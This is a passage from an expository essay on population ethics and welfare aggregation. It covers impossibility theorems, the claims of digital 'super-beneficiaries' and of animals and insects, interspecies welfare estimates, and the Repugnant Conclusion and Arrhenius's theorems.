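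We also assume that copying the whole population doesn't change a ranking, a condition called replication invariance, and that evening out welfare between two people without changing their total doesn't make things worse. Now make a hundred copies of everyone:

| Stage | 100 badly-off people | 900 well-off people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 10 | 100 |
| After the trade that favours the many | 9 | 110 |
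| After one trade that favours the worst-off | 9.05 | 109 |
| After eleven such trades | 9.55 | 99 |

The first trade is acceptable for ten people, so by replication invariance it is also acceptable for a thousand. Next, one badly-off person gains 5 and each of the well-off loses 1. Sharing the 5 among all hundred badly-off people gives each 0.05. Every step in the eleven rounds is at least as good as staying put, so by transitivity the last row is at least as good as the start. But everyone is worse off in the last row, so by the Pareto principle it is worse than the start.

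Each standard theory avoids the impossibility by ruling out one of the trades. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism rule out the second when there are enough well-off people, and leximin rules out the first. Weakening transitivity helps only if we allow cycles. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne prove a similar impossibility in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off* for any ranking that merely avoids cycles. Their proof doesn't need the assumption about evening out welfare.

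They also describe a method that avoids both tyrannies by giving up replication invariance. It multiplies the welfare of the best-off person by 1, the next by 2, the next by 4, and so on down to the worst-off. The worst-off person's weight exceeds all the others combined, so a gain to that person outweighs an equal or smaller loss to each of the others. Large gains to the rest can still outweigh a small enough loss to that person. But duplicating everyone can reverse the ranking of two distributions. With two people, (3, 10) scores 16 and beats (5, 5), which scores 15. With two copies of each person, (3, 3, 10, 10) scores 66 and loses to (5, 5, 5, 5), which scores 75.

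Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, shows that any such compromise has to count people as a share of the population. Even without replication invariance, no transitive ranking that respects the Pareto principle can both protect the worst-off in this way and let large gains to some fixed number of people, say a million, always outweigh a small loss to one. A ranking that protects the worst-off can instead let large gains to a fixed proportion of the population always outweigh that loss. But if the proportion is 60%, gains to 600 people are enough in a population of 1,000 and may not be enough in a population of 10,000, even if the other 9,000 people are unaffected. Separability rules out this dependence on the number of unaffected people.

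## How maximising welfare can sacrifice a species or a class

Maximising total welfare can leave a whole class or species worse off. Suppose we have 100 units of resources to divide between two groups of equal size, D and E. Group D's welfare is 3 times the square root of its share, and group E's is the square root of its share. Extra units help both groups less and less, but D always gets three times as much welfare as E from the same share. Total welfare is highest when one more unit would add the same amount to either group, which happens when D has 90 units and E has 10. D's welfare is then 28.5 and E's is 3.2. Making them equally well off would take the opposite split, with 10 units for D and 90 for E, and each would have a welfare of 9.5.

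Sen used an example of this kind against utilitarianism in *On Economic Inequality* (1973). A disabled person gets half as much welfare as someone else from any given income. A utilitarian dividing a fixed sum between them gives the disabled person less, which adds to the disadvantage they already have. Sen proposed that anyone who would be worse off than another person at every level of income should get the larger share. Utilitarians can reply that disability often makes extra money more useful, because the first few hundred pounds may buy a wheelchair. That is true in many cases, but it makes a disabled person's claim depend on what money can do for them, so someone whose condition no purchase relieves may still get less.

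In Nozick's extreme case, a utility monster gains far more from every sacrifice than its victims lose, so a utilitarian has to sacrifice everyone to it. The square roots in the example prevent this, because group E's first few units always do a lot of good. Without diminishing returns, a tiny difference in efficiency is enough to leave one group with nothing. If every unit adds 3 to D's welfare or 2.9 to E's, however much they already have, total welfare is highest when D gets all 100 units.

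### Super-beneficiaries

The British philosopher Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times as good as the best human one. But he pointed out that millions of extra lives, which we can easily imagine, could have the same effect. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that minds running on computers might one day surpass humans in both quality of life and number. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into welfare, and they describe nine ways a digital mind might become one.

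Digital minds might gain more welfare than humans from the same resources. The energy that keeps one human alive for a month might run ten digital minds for a year, and on fast hardware, each might experience thousands of years in one calendar year. Their pleasures might also be more intense. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal affects those chances as much, so natural selection may have produced pains that are more intense than any pleasure. Designers of digital minds could make pleasures as intense as those pains. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, they could also create minds whose desires are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist.

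*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* criticises that paper for conflating the claim that digital minds could collectively outweigh humanity with the claim that a single digital mind could be better than a human at turning resources into its own welfare. Easy copying could make the first claim true, but not the second. The difference matters for protecting humans because a limit on copying would address the number of digital minds, but not a single mind that had far more at stake than any person.

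Shulman and Bostrom think that people who reject utilitarianism face much the same problem. Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income and counts digital minds as citizens. If digital minds multiply quickly, an equal payment soon falls below what a human needs to survive. If the government tries to give everyone equal benefits instead, most of the money goes to those who are cheapest to help, so the government funds a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human.

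"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" compares three ways of dividing resources between humans and super-beneficiaries, which are digital minds that get far more welfare than humans from the same resources. Humans could get everything, super-beneficiaries could get everything, or, as a compromise, super-beneficiaries could get 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For someone who cares only about total welfare, the compromise is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it more than 90% as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger. If it grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times what humans have today. Without that growth, a 0.01% share would starve almost everyone.

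The compromise may not last, because once super-beneficiaries exist, a utilitarian has a reason to give them the remaining 0.01% as well. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the compromise. They also ask whether it is acceptable to design someone's preferences to guarantee their consent.

### Replacing the living

A maximiser may also have a reason to end existing lives and replace them with happier ones. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer discussed a limited version of this idea in *Practical Ethics* (1979). Defenders of meat had long argued that farm animals owe their lives to the people who eat them. Singer took this argument seriously for animals that live pleasantly, but thought it could not justify factory farms, where the animals' lives are miserable. Suppose a farmer painlessly kills a hen with 10 units of welfare ahead of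 her. No other animal misses her, and her death frees a place for a new hen with 12 units ahead of her. Total welfare rises by 2, so the first hen is what Singer called replaceable.

Singer made an exception for beings that see themselves as existing over time and want to go on living, because creating someone new doesn't give the dead what they wanted. This exception assumes that welfare depends on desires, which hedonists deny, and Singer later became a hedonist. Even if welfare does depend on desires, the newcomer's satisfied desires might outweigh the victim's frustrated ones. Singer considered counting the creation of each desire as a negative that satisfying the desire only cancels. On that view, no new life could be better than neutral, and it would be wrong to have a very happy child who would die with one wish unfulfilled.

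The philosopher Simon Knutsson applies the reasoning to everyone in *The World Destruction Argument*. Suppose 10 billion people each have 50 units of welfare ahead of them, and their replacements would each have 60. Painlessly killing and replacing everyone raises the total from 500 billion to 600 billion, though every living person loses the rest of their life. Utilitarians usually answer that such a plan would cause terror and probably fail. That is a good reason not to try it, but it doesn't help in ranking complete futures, because in one possible future the plan works and nobody expects it.

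One could instead deny that new happy lives make a future better. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". Taken strictly, this view gives us no reason to protect future generations from climate change, so most people reject it. A weaker form gives existing people extra weight. If their welfare counts double, keeping them is worth 1,000 billion units and replacing them is worth 600 billion. But replacement is again the better option once each newcomer would have more than 100 units.

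Digital minds might themselves be the most frequent victims of replacement. A company can delete a program and run the newest version on the same hardware, so Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure towards very short lives. If death is bad only because of the welfare it prevents, a thousand good one-day lives are as good as one equally happy life of a thousand days, but they are much worse if each death is also bad in itself.

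Economists who try to include farm animals in cost-benefit analysis have the hen problem too. If the animals' lives are good overall, the analysis favours farming more of them. *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions* (Dusel and Wieck, 2025) reviews two studies that avoid this result by allowing only negative scores for farm animals. The justification in both is partly that farm animals generally live badly. That is plausible for many farms today, but it leaves open what to do about farms where the animals live well.

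### Predators and other wild animals

The American philosopher Jeff McMahan asked in *The Meat Eaters* (2010), an article for the *New York Times*, whether we should want predators to disappear. Pain is bad for an animal whatever causes it, and predators cause a great deal of it. Suppose people could gradually eliminate carnivorous species, by preventing births or altering their genes so that their descendants ate plants. McMahan argued that if this would prevent more harm than it caused, we would have a reason to do it. He allowed that species might have a value of their own but doubted that it could outweigh so much suffering. He also stressed that nobody knows enough ecology to attempt this now. Without predators, for example, deer may multiply until they starve.

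McMahan's plan would eliminate tigers as a species without requiring anyone to kill a predator. Tom Regan, an American philosopher who defended animal rights, held that a wolf can't violate a sheep's rights because it isn't responsible for what it does, so people have no duty to stop it. Even if people have no such duty, this doesn't show that a future with wolves is better, because the sheep suffers just as much whether or not its rights are violated.

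Besides predation, the debate about wild-animal suffering concerns the many species that produce huge numbers of young, most of which die soon after birth. If a pair of fish produces 1,000 young and the population is stable, about two survive to breed and 998 die. Suppose each survivor has a welfare of 100 and each early death counts as −1. The total is 200 − 998, or −798, and a utilitarian would prefer a world without these fish. If each early death counts as −0.1, the total is about +100 and the utilitarian would want more of them. In 1995 Yew-Kwang Ng used an evolutionary model to argue that nature probably contains more suffering than enjoyment. In 2019 he and Zach Groff found an error in the model, and the corrected version doesn't settle which is greater.

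Helping wild animals needn't eliminate any species. American wildlife officials distribute oral rabies vaccines to protect people, pets and livestock. In *Monetizing Animal Welfare Impacts for Benefit–Cost Analysis* (2024), Budolfson, Espinosa and colleagues point out that economic assessments of these programmes leave out the benefit to the foxes, coyotes and raccoons that would otherwise catch the disease.

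### Very many small animals

In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) asks what a utilitarian should think about insects. He assumes that only pleasure and pain matter, that we should maximise the total balance of pleasure over pain, and that one human can feel more than one ant. Ants could still have more welfare in total. For example, a future with 10 billion people at a welfare of 100 each has a total of 10^12, while a future with 10^19 ants at a welfare of one millionth each has a total of 10^13. The ant future has ten times as much welfare, so on these assumptions it is better. Sebo's name for this result is a play on Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of excellent lives.

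The same arithmetic applies to creatures that probably feel nothing. Nematodes are tiny worms with about 300 neurons each, but they are so numerous that they may have a large share of all the neurons on Earth. Even if there is only a tiny chance that they are sentient (able to feel), a large enough population can have more expected welfare than humanity. Sebo calls this "Pascal's bugging". The problem arises for someone who has to act without knowing whether worms feel anything. In a fully specified future, that uncertainty is gone and only the problem of numbers remains.

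Sebo accepts both results in theory but expects to avoid some of them in practice, because we know much more about how to improve human lives than insect lives, and we don't know whether insects' lives are good or bad overall. Humanity's survival may also be necessary to spread happy life beyond Earth. But this reason protects people only as a means. As Shulman and Bostrom observe, a simple utilitarian would let humanity perish once super-beneficiaries existed and no longer needed us.

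In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo also discusses how the choice could arise without anyone planning it. Warmer climates tend to favour smaller animals, so climate change could lead to a world with more animals and higher total welfare, but lower average welfare. If so, a utilitarian looking only at that period would have to judge climate change good or bad depending mainly on whether small animals had good or bad lives.

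In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) accept that certain ethical principles, if correct, would make humanity a low priority, but add that people may find this absurd enough to reject the principles. Even deep ecologists such as Arne Naess, who have long wanted a less human-centred ethics, don't usually suggest exterminating people in favour of microbes. Sebo replies that self-interest and a poor grasp of large numbers would make the conclusion seem absurd to us even if it were true. His reply weakens the sense of absurdity as evidence against the principles, but gives no independent support to adding up welfare.

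### Comparing welfare across species

The result in favour of the ants depends on the figure of one millionth, which is invented. Better figures are hard to get because the data fit more than one conclusion, as Heather Browning explains in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*. If a pig and a hen score differently on a measure of stress, their feelings may differ, or the same feeling may produce different scores in the two species.

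Animal charities need such comparisons anyway. *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* gives the example of deciding whether tail docking is worse for pigs than beak trimming is for chickens. In 2021, the research organisation Rethink Priorities began a large project on the problem. Its researchers estimated each species' welfare range, the difference between the best and worst states an animal can be in at a given time, with the human range set at 1. They assumed that welfare consists of pleasure and pain, and that equal amounts of welfare matter equally in any species.

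Nobody can measure the intensity of an animal's feelings directly, so the researchers started from theories about what feelings do, such as helping an animal to learn or to choose between options. They searched the scientific literature for more than 90 traits that might accompany a wider range of feeling, and combined the results in several models. They then adjusted the estimates for how quickly each species may experience time and for the probability that it is sentient. These are some of the results, published in 2023:

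| Species | Median | Interval (5th to 95th percentile) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |

The intervals are very wide, and the one for shrimp runs from zero to above the human value. The figures describe the intensity of welfare at a moment, and people live much longer than chickens, so the median for chickens doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person. An animal with a welfare range of 0.5 (half a human's) that lives 10 years has a sixteenth of the lifetime capacity for welfare of a human who lives to 80.

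To apply the figures, we multiply them by the change in an animal's condition. Suppose hens in cages are halfway from neutral to the worst state possible for them, and a cage-free barn would bring them to a quarter of the way. If the best and worst possible states are equally far from neutral, each hen gains 0.332 × 0.25, or about 0.083 of a healthy human year, for every year in the barn. Together, twelve hens would gain about as much in a year as one person gains from an extra year in full health.

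Critics doubt that the traits indicate how intensely an animal can feel. Dusel and Wieck report the objection that a missing trait may not matter to an animal that has no use for it. A solitary animal doesn't suffer from the lack of romantic love, and by a dog's standards, humans' poor sense of smell might seem to lower humans' capacity for welfare. The project also scored most traits as present or absent, though many come in degrees. Rethink Priorities' own researchers find it implausible that bees have a wider welfare range than salmon, but they kept the result because they had no principled way to correct it.

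In the project's book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, editor Bob Fischer presents the results as tentative. The book's average estimates are close to the earlier medians for pigs (0.44) and chickens (0.40) but much higher for carp (0.24), shrimp (0.27) and black soldier flies (0.073). The shrimp figure is almost nine times the earlier one. In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer says that the basic method hasn't changed and that he still thinks many farmed animals can probably feel pains not much less intense than ours.

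Budolfson and Spears, in *Quantifying Animal Well-Being and Overcoming the Challenge of Interspecies Comparisons*, propose a simpler method. Economists often estimate people's welfare from their consumption. Budolfson and Spears replace consumption with a biological measure n, such as the number of neurons. An animal's lifetime welfare is then

n^ψ × f × δ,

where f is how well the animal is doing relative to what is possible for its species, δ is how long it lives, and ψ sets how fast the capacity for welfare rises with n. Suppose an animal has one ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human. If ψ is 1, it takes 10,000 such animals to match one human's capacity at a given time. It takes 100 if ψ is 1/2, and 100 million if ψ is 2. Budolfson and Spears accept that choosing ψ is partly an ethical judgement, and that neuron counts are a crude measure suited to very broad comparisons.

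Dusel and Wieck list estimates for chickens from a paper by Budolfson and Spears, which range from about 0.000003 to 0.017 depending on how neurons relate to welfare. With the higher figure, about 235 hens would have to leave their cages to match a year of healthy human life. With the lower figure, it would take about 1.3 million hens, and with Rethink Priorities' median, twelve. Some philosophers think that every species has the same capacity for welfare, because having one's desires satisfied means the same thing for any animal. A fully satisfied ant would then count as much as a fully satisfied human, and maximising welfare would almost always favour the largest population.

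Consumers make such trade-offs without calculating them. Americans eat much more chicken and much less beef than in the 1970s, which may have lowered carbon emissions per person. But Budolfson, Espinosa and their co-authors note that producing the same amount of meat takes many more chickens than cattle, and that chickens arguably have worse lives. Ignoring the chickens' welfare makes the change look better than it was.

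### Whether a species has interests of its own

All these methods compare individual animals. The American philosopher J. Baird Callicott rejected this approach in *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair* (1980). Following the ecologist Aldo Leopold, he judged actions by whether they preserved the integrity, stability and beauty of the whole community of living things. An individual's value depended on its part in that community. Hunters might therefore have a duty to kill deer to protect a forest, and members of a rare species had a stronger claim than members of a common one.

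Regan called such views "environmental fascism" in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), because they allow people to sacrifice individuals for the good of a larger whole. He held that only individuals have rights and that belonging to a rare species gives an animal no additional rights. He would save one animal of a common species rather than the last two members of a rare one if death would harm that animal more than it would harm either of the two. Callicott later softened his position and gave duties to family and other people priority in many conflicts.

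A species has no welfare of its own, because it feels no pleasure and has no desires. A species can also do well while its members do badly. Chickens outnumber every other kind of bird, largely because people farm them, and many of them live in misery. Callicott could still be right that species have another kind of value. Budolfson, Espinosa and their co-authors allow for this by separating an animal's value as an individual from its value as part of a species. But anyone who values a species' survival for its own sake may have to rank one future above another even though it is better for no individual. That ranking conflicts with the Pareto principle if the same individuals exist in both futures and some are worse off in the one ranked higher.

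An alternative is to give every species equal weight, whatever its population. A species of 10^15 ants would then no longer outweigh a species of 100 rhinos, but each rhino would count as much as 10^13 ants. If biologists reclassified the rhinos as two species of 50, each rhino's weight would double, though its life had not changed.

### What protection costs

Several rules would protect group E from the 90 to 10 split, at very different costs in total welfare:

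| Rule | Units for D and E | Welfare of D and E | Total | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest total | 90, 10 | 28.5, 3.2 | 31.6 | 0% |
| At least 25 units each | 75, 25 | 26.0, 5.0 | 31.0 | 2% |
| Highest sum of square roots | 68, 32 | 24.7, 5.7 | 30.4 | 4% |
| Equal shares | 50, 50 | 21.2, 7.1 | 28.3 | 11% |
| Leximin | 10, 90 | 9.5, 9.5 | 19.0 | 40% |

The first steps towards equality lower the total only slightly because, near the highest total, a unit does almost as much good for one group as for the other. Maximising the prioritarian sum of square roots still gives E less than D, contrary to Sen's proposal. Atkinson's family of formulas gives E the larger share only if γ is above 1.

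Guaranteeing humans a share of resources lowers total welfare much more if a super-beneficiary's gains never diminish. Suppose each unit of resources adds 1,000 to the super-beneficiary's welfare and 1 to a human's. Letting humans keep half of the resources then reduces the possible total by almost half, while letting them keep 0.01% reduces it by about 0.01%. A minimum share can thus have very little effect on the total, provided that a tiny share is enough to live on. If every individual is entitled to one unit, a group that multiplies fast enough will exhaust the 100 units. Setting a minimum for each group instead avoids this, but each member gets less as the group grows.

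Shulman and Bostrom consider limits on reproduction for this reason. They worry that privileges for humans may resemble the doctrines that people once used to justify racial oppression, so they ask whether we would accept the same rule for ourselves. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably introduce quotas or require parents to put up money to support the child. Limits on copying digital minds would pass that test. Reserving a fixed share for humans is harder to defend, though they compare it to supporting minorities whose needs are expensive to meet.

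A right not to be killed rules out replacement. In Knutsson's example, respecting that right means forgoing 100 billion units of welfare, a sixth of what replacement would achieve. A right to keep one's property would also stop a utilitarian from giving it to super-beneficiaries. But neither right determines who gets new resources or public support. Without either right being violated, humans could lose their livelihoods because digital minds worked for less than it costs to feed a person.

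Leximin protects the worst-off group however much other groups lose. If E's welfare were only 0.01 times the square root of its share, leximin would give E all but about a thousandth of a unit and leave both groups with a welfare of 0.1. The highest possible total welfare would be 30. Leximin would therefore sacrifice the efficient group for almost no gain to E.

Giving priority to the worst off also fails to protect human interests against those of ants. It favours humans over beings that are better off, but ants are much worse off than humans. With the numbers in Sebo's case, a prioritarian who adds up the square roots of welfare levels counts a small gain to an ant 10,000 times as much as an equal gain to a person. The American philosopher Peter Vallentyne noted in *Of Mice and Men* (2005) that equality between species similarly seems to require giving mice most of what humans have.

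One solution is to compare each animal with what is possible for its own species, so that a thriving mouse no longer counts as badly off. But Dusel and Wieck describe how this can hide suffering. If today's high-yielding dairy cows set the limits of the scale, a cow may seem to be doing fairly well for her breed, and the case for breeding hardier cows will look weaker than it is.

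## Comparing futures with different numbers of lives

Futures X, Y and Z contain the same three groups, so we can ask which of them is best for each group. But over the long run, almost any large policy changes who comes to exist. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit showed that this causes serious problems for ordinary ideas about harming and benefiting future people.

### Different people in different futures

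Suppose a country can conserve its natural resources or use them up. In two centuries it will have 100 million inhabitants either way, each with a welfare of 70 if it conserves and 40 if it doesn't. But the policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. A child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm and is a different person. After two centuries, nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other. If the country uses up its resources, its future inhabitants will still have lives worth living, and they would never have existed if it had conserved. Depletion therefore makes none of them worse off, yet most of us think it is the worse choice. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

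It also makes the phrase "best for everyone" hard to interpret. Taken literally, X fails this test because group B would do better in Y. But under the two policies, entirely different people will be alive two centuries later. Each policy is therefore the best possible for everyone who lives under it then, unless never existing could be better for them. The test is now too easy to pass, although none of the three original futures could pass it.

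If existing is better for the people at 40 than never existing, depletion benefits them. Philosophers disagree about whether existing can be better for someone than never existing. Broome objected that if existing is better for Ann, then never existing would have been worse for her, but there would have been nobody for it to be worse for. The philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz answered that the comparison can hold in the world where Ann exists without holding in the world where she doesn't. Parfit thought that existing can be good for Ann without being better for her than never existing. Even if existence is a benefit, this doesn't solve the country's problem, because conservation gives a larger benefit to the people who would exist under it.

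Anonymity solves the problem when both futures contain the same number of people. If it applies even between futures with different inhabitants, we can pair each person at 40 with someone at 70, and the Pareto principle then ranks conservation higher. When one future contains more people, some of its inhabitants have no partner, and we have to decide how much a life counts compared with no life. That comparison requires a zero point, which utilitarians didn't need when the same groups existed in every future. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) defines a neutral life as one that is as good for the person living it as something that makes a life neither better nor worse, such as, for a hedonist, an experience that is neither pleasant nor painful. Lives above that level have positive welfare, and lives below it have negative welfare.

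### Four ways to count lives

A population axiology is a theory that ranks futures containing different numbers of lives. Suppose future P contains 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 80, and future Q contains 100 billion people, each with a welfare of 10.

- The total view ranks futures by the sum of everyone's welfare.
- The average view divides that sum by the number of people.
- Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding up. A new life makes the future better only if it is above that level.
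- Person-affecting views hold that one future is better than another only if it is better for someone, and most of them deny that existence can be better for a person than non-existence.

| View | P | Q | Better future |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 800 billion | 1,000 billion | Q |
| Average | 80 | 10 | P |
| Critical level of 5 | 750 billion | 500 billion | P |
| Person-affecting, if nobody exists in both | – | – | Neither |
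| Person-affecting, if everyone in P also exists in Q | 80 each | 10 each for the same people | P |

Person-affecting views give no reason to protect future generations. They also make it hard to explain what it means for a new happy life to be neutral. If a world with Ann at 40 and a world with Ann at 70 are both exactly as good as the same world without her, then they are equally good. But the second is better for Ann, so Broome concluded that "neutral" can't mean "equally good".

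The average view has strange results when lives are bad. If everyone alive is in agony at −100, adding people at −90 raises the average, so on this view it makes the future better. The view can also rank adding bad lives above adding good ones. Starting from P, adding a billion people at −10 lowers the average to about 72, while adding 10 billion people at 10 lowers it to 45. Arrhenius called this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion. Critical-level views imply it too. With a critical level of 5, adding a billion people at −10 lowers the future's value by 15 billion, while adding 10 billion people at 3 lowers it by 20 billion.

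The choice between these views depends largely on whether we accept separability. The average view violates it, because whether a new life raises the average depends on how well off everyone else is, including people who died long ago. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson, whose *Population Issues in Social Choice Theory, Welfare Economics, and Ethics* (2005) collects two decades of work, proved that separability and some other conditions leave only one family of views. The ranking must be complete and transitive, depend only on welfare levels, change smoothly with them, and satisfy the Pareto principle and anonymity. For at least one population, there must also be a welfare level c at which an extra life makes the outcome neither better nor worse. By separability, c must then be the same for every population, since the people already there are unaffected.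 Each life with welfare w adds g(w) − g(c) to the total, where g rises with welfare. If g is a straight line, this is an ordinary critical-level view, and if c is also zero, it is the total view. If g flattens out, it is a prioritarian version.

The only remaining choice is the value of c, and every option has an unwelcome consequence. If c is zero, Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion follows: for any population of excellent lives, there is a better one made up only of lives barely worth living. On the total view, for example, a trillion people at 1 are better than P. If c is above zero, the Sadistic Conclusion follows, and enough lives just above c would still outweigh P. If c is below zero, enough lives of mild misery would also outweigh P.

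A variable-value view gives up separability by making each extra life count for less as the population grows. One version multiplies the average by 10n ÷ (n + 10), where n is the population in billions. This factor never reaches 10, so any number of people at 1 scores less than 10, and P, which scores 400, is better. But adding a billion people at −10 to P gives 376, which is better than the 300 from adding 10 billion people at 10. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022) showed in *Revisiting variable-value population principles* that variable-value views that avoid the Repugnant Conclusion imply the Sadistic one.

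In *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025), Sakamoto found rankings outside this class that avoid both conclusions. Any such ranking must violate at least one premise of Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson's theorem. Sakamoto doesn't consider this a solution, because the impossibility returns if we also want to avoid other, similar conclusions.

Tarsney and Thomas argue that views that reject separability may still rank options as if it held when the choice doesn't affect most of the population. Suppose a trillion past lives had an average welfare of 1. Adding the people in P raises the overall average by 0.78, and adding those in Q raises it by 0.82, so the average view now ranks Q above P, as a view with a critical level of 1 would. If the past lives averaged 0 instead, adding 4 trillion people at 1 would raise the average more than adding P would, so the average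 view doesn't fully escape the Repugnant Conclusion either.

### The Mere Addition Paradox

Parfit also reached the Repugnant Conclusion without assuming the total view, using premises that many opponents of that view accept. In the following version of his argument, each row is meant to be at least as good as the one above it.

| Future | People and welfare |
| --- | --- |
| P | 10 billion at 80 |
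| P+ | 10 billion at 80 and 90 billion at 5 |
| R | 100 billion at 15 |
| R+ | 100 billion at 15 and 900 billion at 1 |
| T | 1,000 billion at 3 |

P+ adds people with lives worth living and leaves everyone else as they were. It seems this can't make things worse. R has as many people as P+, but its welfare is equally distributed and averages 15 instead of 12.5. Rocché's *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction* gives the principle behind this step, which Ng called Non-Antiegalitarianism: if two populations are the same size, one with both higher average welfare and more equality is better. The same two steps lead from R to T, with the second raising the average from 2.4 to 3. If "at least as good as" is transitive, a trillion people with lives barely worth living are better than 10 billion with excellent ones.

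The average view rejects the first step. Someone might also reject it because P+ is unequal, but nobody in P+ has less than they would have had in P, and we can imagine that the two groups live on different planets and never meet. We can also strengthen the first step by making the original people better off when we add the others, raising them from 80 to 81.

Some people also reject the step from P+ to R, in which the 10 billion lose 65 each so that the 90 billion can gain 10 each. In the step from R+ to T, 100 billion people lose 12 each so that others can gain 2 each. Supporters of limited aggregation may consider the smaller gains irrelevant. But adding more intermediate futures can make every loss and gain about equal in size, and these supporters then face the same difficulty they already have with chains of slightly milder harms.

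### A proof in two conditions

Arrhenius has proved six theorems showing that attractive conditions on a population axiology can't all hold. *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, by Thomas, gives short versions of the proofs. The simplest needs only two conditions besides transitivity. Suppose welfare comes in small steps, each worth about as much as the pleasure of eating a gram of chocolate. Excellent lives are at level 100, and lives barely worth living are at levels 1 to 3.

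- Egalitarian Dominance: if everyone in one population is at the same level, and everyone in another population of the same size is below that level, the first is better.
- Quantity: for any number of people at a positive level above 1, some number of people one step lower is at least as good.

Under Quantity, a gain in the number of lives can make up for a small enough loss in their quality. Suppose there are m people at level 100, where m can be any number.

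1. By Quantity, there is a number n₁ such that n₁ people at 99 are at least as good as m people at 100.
2. By Quantity again, there is a number n₂ such that n₂ people at 98 are at least as good as n₁ people at 99.
3. After 98 such steps we reach n₉₈ people at level 2. By transitivity, they are at least as good as the m people at 100.
4. By Egalitarian Dominance, n₉₈ people at 3 are better than n₉₈ people at 2.
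5. By transitivity, n₉₈ people at 3 are better than m people at 100.

Since m could be any number, this is the Repugnant Conclusion. If each step requires 10% more people, the final population is about 11,000 times the size of the first, so it needn't be unimaginably large. Anyone who rejects the conclusion but keeps transitivity and Egalitarian Dominance must either deny that small steps can lead from the first population's level of welfare to the last's, or say that at some level of welfare, no increase in numbers makes up for each person losing a gram of chocolate's worth of welfare.

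### Arrhenius's theorem

Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, so a theorem that assumes it is false won't persuade them. Arrhenius therefore assumed instead that the Very Repugnant Conclusion is false. According to this conclusion, for any population of excellent lives and any number of terrible lives, the terrible lives together with enough lives barely worth living would be better than the excellent lives. The total view implies this too. For example, a billion people at −100 and a trillion at 1 have a total of 900 billion, which is more than P's 800 billion.

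Arrhenius's 2011 theorem states that no population axiology meets all of the following conditions:

- Egalitarian Dominance, as above.
- General Non-Extreme Priority: a slight loss to one person, however badly off, can be made up for if enough other people have excellent lives instead of lives barely worth living.
- Non-Elitism: a slight loss to one person can be made up for by raising enough worse-off people to that person's new level, at least when everyone else's welfare lies between the levels of the two.
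- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of terrible lives such that adding any number of lives with positive welfare is at least as good as adding the terrible ones.
- Weak Quality Addition: there is some number of terrible lives such that, whatever population we start with, adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding those terrible lives and any number of lives barely worth living.

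The proof combines many small trades. It starts with some excellent lives and a large background population at level 3. Repeated use of General Non-Extreme Priority lets us lower some of the people at level 3 to terrible lives if enough others rise to excellent ones. Weak Non-Sadism lets us replace the terrible lives with a vast number of lives at level 1. Repeated use of Non-Elitism then lets us lower all the excellent lives to level 2 if we raise enough of the lives at level 1 to the same level. Egalitarian Dominance implies that it would be better for everyone to be at level 3. So adding a vast number of people at level 3 to the original background is better than adding the excellent lives. Finally, applying General Non-Extreme Priority again turns some of these extra lives into terrible ones, which contradicts Weak Quality Addition.

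Thomas found a mistake in Arrhenius's proof, which actually shows that the choice of background population may depend on how many terrible lives there are and how bad they are. Thornley, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, points out that the theorem therefore needs a slightly stronger version of Weak Quality Addition than Arrhenius's. The list uses this stronger version, which seems hardly less plausible than his.

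Arrhenius notes that his result holds even if we know everyone's welfare on a single scale with a meaningful zero. Comparing welfare between groups therefore doesn't help here, although it offered a way out of Arrow's theorem. He doesn't think denying transitivity helps much either. When he restates his theorems in terms of which population someone ought to choose, they lead to situations in which every available choice is wrong.

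Someone who rejects the first step of the Mere Addition Paradox can reject Weak Non-Sadism for the same reason. They already believe that adding enough barely good lives to an excellent population makes it much worse, perhaps worse than adding a few terrible lives would. It is harder to deny that a large enough population of terrible lives, on its own, is worse than any population of good ones.

### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

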